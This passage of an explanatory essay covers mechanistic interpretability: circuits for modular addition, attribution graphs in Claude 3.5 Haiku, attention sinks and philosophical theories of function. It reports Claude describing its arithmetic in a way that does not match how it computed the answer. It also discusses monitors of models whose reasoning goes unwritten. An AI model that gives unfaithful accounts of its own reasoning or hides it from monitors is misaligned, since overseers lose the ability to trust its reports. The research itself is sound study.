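Someone who understands this circuit can answer many questions about it without running it. Inputs of 60 and 90 would also give 37, because they too add up to 150. With equal weights, removing frequency 14 would shrink 37's lead over the best wrong answer from 2.4 to 1.5, but 37 would still win. The method would work even if the pair never appeared in training, because it doesn't depend on remembering pairs.

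The account doesn't explain why the network uses those five frequencies, or what else it might have learned. To find out, researchers have to train more networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers settled on between three and eight frequencies, while a simpler type of network used every distinct frequency available. Changing the training settings could also produce qualitatively different mechanisms. The circle method is not a quirk of one architecture, however, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds an image-generating network using the same identities. (Why training arrives at this method in the first place is a question about the training run.)

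Even a full catalogue of what other networks learn would not be a list of rejected alternatives, because nobody considered and rejected frequency 15 as the lift engineers did 500 ms.

A mechanism can depend on a condition that nobody had to assume. The circuit works only because its waves repeat every 113 numbers, so it would give wrong answers for sums modulo 127. In the lift, the timeout depends on the door moving no faster than 0.5 m/s, and the engineers also assumed a top speed of 0.3 m/s. An engineer fitting a faster motor needs the 0.5 m/s figure most, and could work it out from the mechanism and the 100 mm limit even if no document recorded the assumption. A good circuit account might therefore supply some of what an assessor wants from a record of assumptions, but it would not supply the 100 mm limit.

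### 36 + 59, and the model's own version

Unlike the adding network, which does only one thing, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a vast number of abilities besides addition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second system, called a replacement model, with 30 million features that stand in for the original's neurons and are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each contributed to the next.

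The graph for 36 + 59 contains the two paths mentioned earlier. In the first, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It is also active in unexpected contexts, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Because 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is stronger evidence that the feature was doing addition than a change to an arbitrary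 year would have been.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, but the graph contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

Claude's reply is a good justification of the answer, since carrying the 1 does give 95. But like the new engineer's remark about the 200 ms timeout, it has nothing to do with how the answer came about.

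The reply isn't a design rationale for the circuit either. If Claude had described the two paths correctly, it would have given a true report of a mechanism, but still not a design rationale. Kinnard and Dunlop could explain why their light beam was there because they had decided to put it there, but Claude didn't design its own circuits. Better self-reports from models would therefore be useful evidence about how they work, but they wouldn't give an assessor the reason for any part.

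Some graphs do contain what looks like a rationale. When Claude was given a line of verse ending in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit". In a medical example, the description of a pregnant patient activated features for gallbladder disorders and for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Claude suggested asking about the patient's vision, which fits pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder.

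In both examples, the network represented an option that it then didn't use, and researchers could find that option by looking inside the network. That comes closer to "alternatives considered and rejected" than anything in the adding network. But these are alternative answers, such as a different rhyme or diagnosis. They would help explain why a model gave a particular piece of advice, but not why it has this circuit for choosing rhymes rather than another.

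### Many circuits, one behaviour

Searches for circuits are less repeatable than looking up the lift's timeout in its source file, where an engineer will find the same code each time. Makou and colleagues tested this with a simple copying task. If a sequence contains A B C D and later A B C again, the model should continue with D. They used an automated procedure that starts with all the connections between a model's components and prunes those whose removal least affects the output.

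They ran this procedure on five sets of inputs: one made from common words and word fragments, one from rare ones, two from frequency bands in between, and a mixed control. Three runs per set on each of five models produced 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare words and fragments were consistently larger. These differences appear to suggest that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

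Further tests went against that conclusion. Connections found only with one band also helped with the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between bands without disrupting the computation. Repeated searches on the same band also found different circuits. Makou and colleagues argue that the circuits differ because several connections can often do the same job, and small differences in the input can change which ones the procedure selects.

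A failure to find different mechanisms could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, the researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules and confirmed that six of these networks used different components for each rule. The same tests detected the difference. They might still miss finer differences, such as those between features inside one component, which the study did not examine.

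This non-uniqueness is fairly mild, because all the circuits carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits met the field's usual criteria, and so did several interpretations. When more than one interpretation meets those criteria, researchers can't use the criteria alone to determine what the network is computing.

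A trace has to link a requirement to something definite in the network. A list of connections may not be definite enough, because another search might produce a different list. A description of the computation would be more stable, but the assessor would need to know how well the researchers had tested it against alternative descriptions.

The choice of test also affects how good a circuit looks. Some researchers test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of its parts, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search selected.

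An unsuitable measurement can also hide a simple mechanism. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use a messy blend of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a form of analysis suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Relabeling each number by its exponent leaves only a few frequencies and reveals that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

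### Causal relevance and causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which means that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the part performs. If somebody cuts the power to a lift door's controller, the door stops reversing for passengers. The power supply is therefore causally relevant to the reversing, but it doesn't detect passengers.

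When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing immediately deteriorates sharply. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The immediate deterioration seems to come from the shock to other circuits downstream, so it is poor evidence that the region itself produces the song. In a language model, removing a component can instead make that component look less important than it was, because later components may partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

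Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs and predicting where removing it should and should not have an effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives an example in which two features in a model both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature's connections to later features suggested that it dealt with colours written as computer codes, so the researchers asked for the code for green. Inhibiting the second feature then changed the answer to the code for blue.

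The computer-code feature would have looked irrelevant without that second question. The account of the adding network does well by Hu and colleagues' standard, since it gives formulas for what most of the neurons compute, and the researchers substituted those formulas for the neurons. The journal example also does well, but few results from large models are as specific.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

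In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), tested a replacement for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. The replacement's top prediction for the next word or word fragment matched the original's about half the time.

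For an individual prompt, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but the correction has no interpretation. The graphs trace information after it has moved from earlier words, but they don't explain how the model selects which words to draw it from. Even after the researchers discard the less important features, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, which somebody has to group and label by hand.

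For a safety case, gaps in a circuit explanation matter most when a search finds nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues thought their method had a significant chance of missing a dangerous computation, so finding nothing should reduce suspicion only a little.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities, as Lindsey described in December 2026, partly because it had proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and partly because there was a growing need to find out why models misbehave, including in real cyberattacks on other people's systems. Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less dependable way to do this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is having more success translating internal activity into ordinary language, and Anthropic already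 uses monitors based on this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the common view that most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main job. He thinks much of the remaining jumble comes from neurons starting to respond to related things. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

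Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. If it holds up, researchers could study neurons directly instead of relying on a replacement model that often disagrees with the original. They would have a much better list of parts, but they would still need to work out how those parts together produce a given behaviour. That step took most of the effort even in a network with 512 neurons.

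## Function: whether training gives a part a purpose

Researchers who learn what a part of a network does often also describe what it is for. For example, they call a neuron a cat detector, as if detecting cats were its job. Nobody gave the neuron that job, so this may be only a manner of speaking. Biologists have the same difficulty when they say what hearts are for, because nobody designed hearts either.

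### Pumping blood and making a noise

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both can be useful, since a doctor learns a good deal from the noise, but almost everyone would say the heart is for pumping. Two theories from the 1970s explain this differently.

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's causal-role function is what it contributes to a capacity of a larger system, according to a good analysis of how that system works. A part's function therefore depends on which capacity somebody wants to explain. Pumping is the heart's function in the circulatory system because it helps deliver oxygen around the body. The noise the heart makes doesn't help deliver oxygen, but it does help a doctor detect a leaky valve, so making a noise is also a function of the heart if the system is a doctor examining a patient.

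Larry Wright had proposed two years earlier that a part's function explains why the part is there. On this theory, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and animals whose hearts pumped badly left fewer offspring. The noise hearts make did not contribute to this. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect that explains why the part came to exist or has stayed. Wright meant the definition to cover artefacts too. A lift's light beam is there because it detects passengers, not because people can use it to hold the lift for a colleague.

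The theories disagree about broken parts. A stopped heart can't pump, so pumping is no longer its function in Cummins's sense. In Wright's sense, pumping is still its function, and the heart is failing to perform it. Engineers can call a part faulty because it doesn't meet a written requirement, but nobody writes requirements for individual circuits. Calling a circuit faulty therefore requires another standard, which a selected function could provide.

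Experiments on a finished network reveal causal-role functions. When Nanda and his colleagues removed a frequency from the adding network, the error rose, which showed that the frequency helps the trained network add. Whether the circuit also has a selected function depends on what happened during training.

### Reasons that nobody had

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that natural selection produces real reasons for a design even though nobody thought of them. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes the 1983 article in which he argued this. Some ground-nesting birds flap about as if they had a broken wing when a predator approaches, which draws it away from their chicks. Dennett wrote out the reasoning a bird would need to do this on purpose: the predator will soon find my chicks; it would chase me instead if it thought it could catch me; and it would think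 so if I seemed unable to fly.

Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. A real bird probably just feels an urge to do "that silly broken-wing dance". But the reasoning still explains why the behaviour evolved, because the dance fools predators. Dennett called such a reason a free-floating rationale. In a 2014 article he distinguished "how come" explanations, which describe the process that led to something, from "what for" explanations, which give its purpose, and argued that evolution starts with "how come" and arrives at "what for". He wrote that "there were reasons before there were reason representers", just as asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists.

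Free-floating rationales are more than a figure of speech because they can be wrong. For example, if the eye-like spots on some moths' wings are there to deceive predators that hunt by sight, moths whose only predators are bats shouldn't have them.

Benzon accepts nearly all of this but thinks the term turns an idea into a thing. On his view, the rationale exists in the minds of people who study the bird, and it corresponds to a pattern in the world. The facts about the moths are the same whoever is right, but Benzon's version is safer for neural networks because it makes clear that the researcher is doing the reasoning. A researcher who claims that a circuit exists in order to do something has supplied that reason, and still has to show that the training run contains the matching pattern.

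David Marr asked a more modest "why" at the highest of his three levels of analysis. His example was why a supermarket cash register adds prices instead of multiplying them. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which goods reach the till, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Unlike multiplication, addition meets all these conditions.

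In the same sense, the adding network's circle method fits modular addition. Giving a free-floating rationale would mean also claiming that the network has this method because it fits.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

The argument that training supplies such reasons is short:

1. A part has a selected function if some process keeps it because of one of its effects.
2. Training keeps weights because they lower the error.
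3. Circuits consist of weights and their connections, so circuits have selected functions.

The opening premise counts too many effects as functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak remains because it knocked him out, but nobody would say that knocking him out is its function. A common fix is to also require a process that repeatedly favours parts with the effect over rivals without it. Natural selection does this over many generations. Training is also repetitive, but it is less obvious that it involves rivals.

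In natural selection, some variants in a population leave more offspring than others, and the rest die out. Gradient descent adjusts a single network step by step, with no population of variants to select from.

Defenders of the analogy can treat the possible steps as the rivals. The weights could move in countless directions, and gradient descent takes the one in which the error falls fastest. The mathematics is also close. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank derives a single equation that covers natural selection, the Adam method that microgpt uses, and stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses only a sample of the data:

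Δθ = M*f* + *b* + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, or in the traits of a population. The force *f* pushes towards better performance in proportion to the slope, and M rescales that push. *b* includes momentum, which carries earlier movement into the present step, and ξ is random noise.

Sharing an equation doesn't give gradient descent a population. The steps it doesn't take never exist as networks, so none of them can fail. But Wright's definition doesn't mention a population. It requires that the part be there because of its effect, and weights meet that requirement. Suppose a weight has a slope of −0.2, so that raising it would lower the error. With a learning rate of 0.01, it goes up by 0.002. Had the slope been +0.2, it would have gone down by 0.002. At every step, the weight's new value depends on how it affects the error, whereas the gas leak had its effect only once.

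*Optimisation*, an essay on how things come to be good at achieving an outcome, distinguishes selecting for an outcome from predicting how to reach it, and allows that the two often mix. Gradient descent seems to mix them. It uses the slope to predict the effect of a small change without trying it, whereas evolution has to try each mutation. But the prediction covers only one small step. An engineer who adds a timeout to a door has the finished door in mind, while no step of gradient descent includes a prediction of the finished circuit.

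The word "keeps" in the argument is harder to defend, because a part can survive training without being useful. If a weight has no effect on the error, its slope is zero and gradient descent leaves it unchanged, just as it does a weight already at its best value. Developers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and this is the closest training comes to removing useless parts. Frank's equation also allows for useless changes, since momentum and noise can move a weight in a direction that doesn't help.

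Training also adjusts weights to lower the total error, and a drop in total error doesn't show which of a circuit's effects was responsible. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this problem with a child's toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects them because they are small, and their color plays no part. To show that a neuron's function is to detect cats, a researcher has to show that detecting cats lowered the error and didn't just accompany the effect that did.

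### Spandrels, cuckoos and checkpoints

Biologists argued about this problem in 1979, when Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of splitting organisms into traits and inventing a use for each one, then inventing another whenever the first turned out to be wrong. Their analogy was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the round arches that support the dome. Any dome built on round arches has spandrels, but the mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics.

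Naomi Saphra made a related charge against interpretability researchers in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She uses the term for explaining a network from its final state alone, while ignoring how it developed. Her example is the old European belief that a small bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to show Christian hospitality. We can easily miss that the bird is being tricked if we don't consider how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved.

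A part of a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or may have needed an earlier part in order to form, as complex eyes needed simple light sensors. Parts may also have competed with each other. Some parts may be side effects of training, which Saphra compares to the large share of our DNA that has no influence on our bodies.

Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. She needed them in her own work after her co-authors trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points. The trained models formed clusters that handled new kinds of text differently, but one cluster might have contained only slower learners that would eventually join the other. The checkpoints showed that models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some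 other models did move to the better cluster.

Watching a network develop can't establish causes by itself because, as Saphra notes, causal claims require interventions. She also allows that people could recognise some functions without knowing a part's history: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The last example is ironic, since Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood and presumably found this obvious.

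A researcher could take Saphra's advice and still make the mistake that Gould and Lewontin described. "This circuit formed because it lowered the error" is an explanation based on training, but it remains untested until someone changes the training and checks whether the circuit still forms.

### Cat neurons

Researchers have done this with the single-class neurons in image classifiers, such as cat neurons, that Saphra suggested may be vestigial. These neurons look essential because they appear throughout such networks, and it seems natural to find a cat neuron in a network that has to recognise cats.

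Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, gave each neuron a selectivity score:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and *b* its average response to all the others. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. If it averages 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for everything else, it scores 0.5.

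Removing cat neurons from a trained network wouldn't show whether the network had to learn them, because the rest of the network trained with them present and other neurons may do the same thing. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty for selectivity to the usual prediction error during training. In ResNet18, a fairly small network trained on Tiny ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy on new images rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, the network was still about as accurate as one trained without the penalty. When they rewarded selectivity instead, accuracy fell even at the weakest setting, and at stronger settings it dropped to about 25%.

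The results from other networks were less striking. On a simpler set of images, ResNet20 gained no accuracy from the penalty. It lost none when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. Biderman and colleagues go too far when they write that researchers found these neurons to "damage model performance", since suppressing them helped only one of the networks. The more general finding is that networks learn more selectivity than they need.

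In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined why training produces class-selective neurons. They followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs, or complete passes through its training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block of layers, which feeds the final choice of class. In the trained network, removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers did less harm than removing neurons at random.

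The researchers then applied a strong penalty in those layers, starting at different times. Accuracy suffered throughout training when they applied it from the beginning, but if they waited until after any of the first five epochs, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. They concluded that cat neurons in these layers help at the start of training and later survive as vestiges, an explanation that Biderman and colleagues accept.

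Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the layers of a new network behave so simply that they all learn crude shortcuts from image to class together, and that the later layers rely on selective neurons in the earlier ones. The layers did represent images in very similar ways during the first few epochs and then diverged.

The evidence that these neurons matter little later is stronger than the evidence that the network needed them at first. The harmful penalty was 20 times as strong as the one that worked best for Leavitt and Morcos. A penalty of their strength made little difference to ResNet-50, no matter when in training it began. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also hurt the network. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but any strong penalty or reward might disrupt training this early.

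If the vestige account is right, the neuron acquired a selected function in the first epoch because it lowered the error, but its causal role has since shrunk. An assessor who relied on the explanation "this neuron exists because it lowered the error" would therefore credit the neuron with a job it has largely stopped doing in the finished network.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks in language models are a more disputed case. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and parts called attention heads move information between them. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then adds up the information they carry in proportion to those weights. The usual formula, softmax, makes the weights add up to 1. Many heads put most of the weight on the first token, even when it only marks the beginning of the text. A token that draws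 attention in this way, for no evident reason, is called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the marker receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

The researchers first argue that sinks "must provide an important mechanism" because they are widespread and gradient descent produces them. Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of inference, since spandrels are widespread too. But the researchers also tested whether sinks have a particular use, which is to limit how much information the tokens share. Each layer of a transformer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing would leave all the tokens looking alike. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a token carrying almost nothing adds almost nothing to the mix. In Google's Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such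 as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the rest of the network much more when they had removed the marker. They also examined a head that reacts to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, it attends to the marker, which contributes less than any other token.

Sinks are unavoidable in at least one task, as Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved. When a trigger token appears, the head must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. Its output is

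output = α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₙ*v*ₙ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

where α is the weight on a token and *v* is what that token contributes. The weights can't all be zero, so a head that has to output nothing must put its weight on tokens that contribute nothing. Ordinary tokens can't be among them, because the head needs their content when the trigger appears. That leaves the marker. As the error approaches zero, the weight on the marker must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. With a different formula that lets all the weights be zero, a head can do the task perfectly without a sink.

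The sink is therefore necessary only because developers chose softmax. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested other choices by training language models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the proportion of heads with a strong sink and the perplexity, a measure of error. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

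| Change to the model or its training | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head, responding to the current input | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head, fixed after training | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Training error counted only from about the 1,024th token onwards | 13.0% | 10.1 |

A gate is an extra part that can turn down a head's output. When the gate could respond to the input, the sinks almost disappeared and the model predicted text just as well. A fixed gate made little difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a "learned workaround" for a missing gate. This result is much better evidence for a selected function than how common sinks are, because if training produces sinks because they silence heads, sinks should become rare once a gate can do that instead.

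Sun and colleagues infer from the last row of the table that sinks are a by-product of training on short stretches of text, where it helps to ignore distant tokens. But Barbero and colleagues had predicted that longer texts would produce more sinks, because longer texts cause more mixing. In their small models of about 120 million weights, sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens and became common as the texts grew longer. Sun and colleagues found sinks in 42.1% of heads even when the longest texts had only 256 tokens. The models differ greatly in size and the two teams varied different things, so both sets of results may be sound. But a general explanation of how training produces sinks would have to account for both, and neither team's explanation obviously does.

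Attention sinks also arise through different mechanisms in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce sinks in GPT-2 and notes that each is dispensable, since other models have sinks without it. The fact that different mechanisms produce sinks suggests that sinks are useful, as with wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats. But a constraint the models share, such as softmax, could also explain the similarity.

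Sinks also don't all have the same role. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that suppress a head's output from those that pass on content. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), the first token can matter to the whole network even when many of the heads that attend to it are expendable. In models that take in images as well as text, any sinks in the image may do very little. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in some of these models, removing an image sink shifted its attention to the sink in the text and barely changed the answers.

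Claims about function can easily slip into claims about intention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports an experiment that set the first token's contribution to zero in heads with strong sinks, with no loss of performance. The paper calls this strong evidence of "intentional behavior" and says the model "deliberately suppresses" the contribution. The experiment shows that the contribution was useless in those heads, but it is no more evidence of intention than a bird's broken-wing dance is.

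### No alternatives, no assumptions, nobody to ask

If Sun and colleagues are right that attention sinks exist because they let a head do nothing when it has nothing to add, that would be a free-floating rationale, and quite a good one. It would still lack most of what the lift engineers could say about their 200 ms timeout.

The engineers considered 100 ms and 500 ms and rejected both. During an ordinary training run, nobody compares a sink with a gate, and gradient descent can't add a gate to an architecture without one. Sun and colleagues compared the two, but in networks they trained for the purpose. A developer who reads their results and still leaves out the gate can record the reasons for that choice but, like the newcomer who keeps 200 ms, can't use them to explain the sinks in an existing model.

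The engineers knew that their timeout also depended on an assumption about the door's top speed. Sinks depend on the heads being able to attend to the first token, but nobody stated this in advance. Barbero and colleagues cite earlier work on models that save memory by attending only to recent text, which found that performance held up only if the models could still attend to the sink tokens. In one of their own models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing the marker raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 1,900.

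If the timeout turns out to be too long, an assessor can ask the engineers why they chose it, and they can admit a mistake and shorten it. An assessor can also ask Barbero or Sun to defend an explanation of attention sinks, but neither of them decided that Llama should have attention sinks.

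## Explaining a circuit by the training objective

We can explain why something has a feature even if nobody designed it. For example, planets are round because, in a body that large, gravity pulls down anything that sticks out too far. This is a good explanation because it rules out other shapes, such as cubes, but it doesn't explain why Mars is smaller than Earth.

Explaining a circuit by its training objective means claiming that, given the objective, the architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights, such as gradient descent), we should expect training to produce this circuit rather than others. Saying that the circuit lowered the error is not enough, because that would be true of almost anything useful that training could have produced. Philosophers call questions of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive. To answer one, a researcher has to name the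 alternatives and show why training was unlikely to produce them.

### Why waves rather than a lookup table?

The adding network places numbers on circles and adds their angles, but a network could instead store every answer. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes one that does so with two neurons for each pair of numbers. For sums modulo 113, it needs 25,538 neurons and makes no mistakes. Either network can bring the prediction error arbitrarily close to zero if its weights are large enough, so prediction error alone gives no reason to expect circles.

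Morwani and colleagues proved that a small penalty on large weights is enough to favour the circles, at least in a network simpler than Nanda's transformer. It has one layer of neurons. Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights, *u*, *v* and *w*, and adds this much to the score of a possible answer *c*:

(*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² × *w*(*c*)

The proof concerns the network's margin. For each pair of numbers, the right answer's score differs from the highest wrong answer's score by some amount, and the margin is the smallest value of right minus wrong across all pairs. Doubling every weight multiplies the margin by eight, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same overall size.

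An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues connects the margin to training when the objective is prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the network that minimises this objective approaches the largest margin possible for the size of its weights. Roughly, once every answer is right, only a bigger lead can lower the error further, and the penalty favours getting that lead with the smallest possible weights.

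It remains to find the weights with the largest margin.

1. Replace the smallest lead with an average over all pairs and all wrong answers. The average is just the sum of what the neurons contribute, so it is enough to find the best single neuron of a given size.
2. Expand the square into *u*(*a*)² + *v*(*b*)² + 2*u*(*a*)*v*(*b*). The squared terms don't help on average. For a fixed *a*, the right answer runs through all 113 numbers as *b* does, so *u*(*a*)² raises right and wrong answers equally. The same goes for *v*(*b*)². Only the product 2*u*(*a*)*v*(*b*)*w*(*c*) matters.
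3. Write each list as a sum of waves with frequencies from 1 to 56, which is possible for any 113 numbers that average zero. Over all pairs, waves of different frequencies cancel out. Each frequency then contributes an amount proportional to *U* × *V* × *W* × cos(*x* + *y* − *z*), where *U*, *V* and *W* are the heights of the three waves and *x*, *y* and *z* are their phases, or starting angles.
4. Choose phases with *x* + *y* = *z*. The cosine is then 1, its maximum, and this costs no extra weight.
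5. Put everything into one frequency. The neuron's size limits the sum of the squared heights. If all three waves have height 1 at a single frequency, their product is 1. Splitting the same size evenly between two frequencies cuts each height to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a total of only 0.71.
6. Check that averaging didn't hide a weak spot. Morwani and colleagues built a network with eight such neurons for each of the 56 frequencies, 448 in all. Before scaling, it gives the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer −0.5, whatever the pair. Since all the leads are equal, the smallest lead equals the average, and no network of the same size can do better.

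Each neuron in the best network therefore has a cosine in each of its three lists, all at one frequency, even though the problem was stated without cosines. At equal size, this network's margin is about 7.6 times that of the lookup table, even when the table's weights are balanced as favourably as possible. The claim requires a specific alternative and a reason why training should avoid it. Here the alternative is the lookup table, and the reason is its smaller margin.

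### What the proof leaves out

The proof identifies the lowest point of the objective, but gradient descent may not reach it, so Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons on sums modulo 71. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly all of each neuron's input weights fitted a wave of one frequency. They also tried a more common type of neuron and penalty, neither of which the proof covers. The waves were then slightly less pure, with about 90% of a typical neuron's strength at one frequency.

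The other assumptions are harder to set aside. The neurons must square their input, the penalty must measure size in a particular way that suits the proof, and the training set must contain every pair. Nanda's network was a transformer that trained on 30% of the pairs and ended up with five frequencies, whereas any maximum-margin network in the theorem uses all 56. The theorem therefore explains the waves but not how many of them a transformer will have. It also can't explain how Nanda's network learned to add pairs it had never seen, because the theorem assumes training on every pair.

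According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), there is still no precise explanation of how these waves emerge. The paper makes some progress by tracking the training of a similar network, which learns the waves one at a time.

### Predicting mistakes from next-word prediction

Commercial language models are far too complicated for a proof like this. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead tried to predict the mistakes these models make. (Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it.) Using what they call a teleological, or goal-based, approach, they ask what habits a model's training task, training text and architecture would encourage.

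One prediction follows from Bayes' rule, according to which

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output)

The last term is how likely the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. It shouldn't matter when a question has only one right answer, because every other output should then have a probability of zero. But a model's estimates are never perfect, so several outputs keep some probability, and the last term favors the more ordinary-looking text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.

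They tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make these less likely, they swapped some words for improbable ones of the same length, so this one became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the middle words made the sentences less likely still. For a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the procedure is the same for both. When asked to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

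They also predicted that models would do better at tasks common on the internet than at equally simple but rare ones. GPT-4's scores are in the table.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula | × 9/5, then + 32: 33% | × 7/5, then + 31: 0% |
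| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

GPT-4 scored 76% on a cipher that shifts letters by 3, the shift Julius Caesar used. It could also handle a shift of 1, but almost never a shift of 2. It is hard to explain this pattern by the difficulty of the task alone. Sorting numbers is a useful check because people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on the first and 80% on the second.

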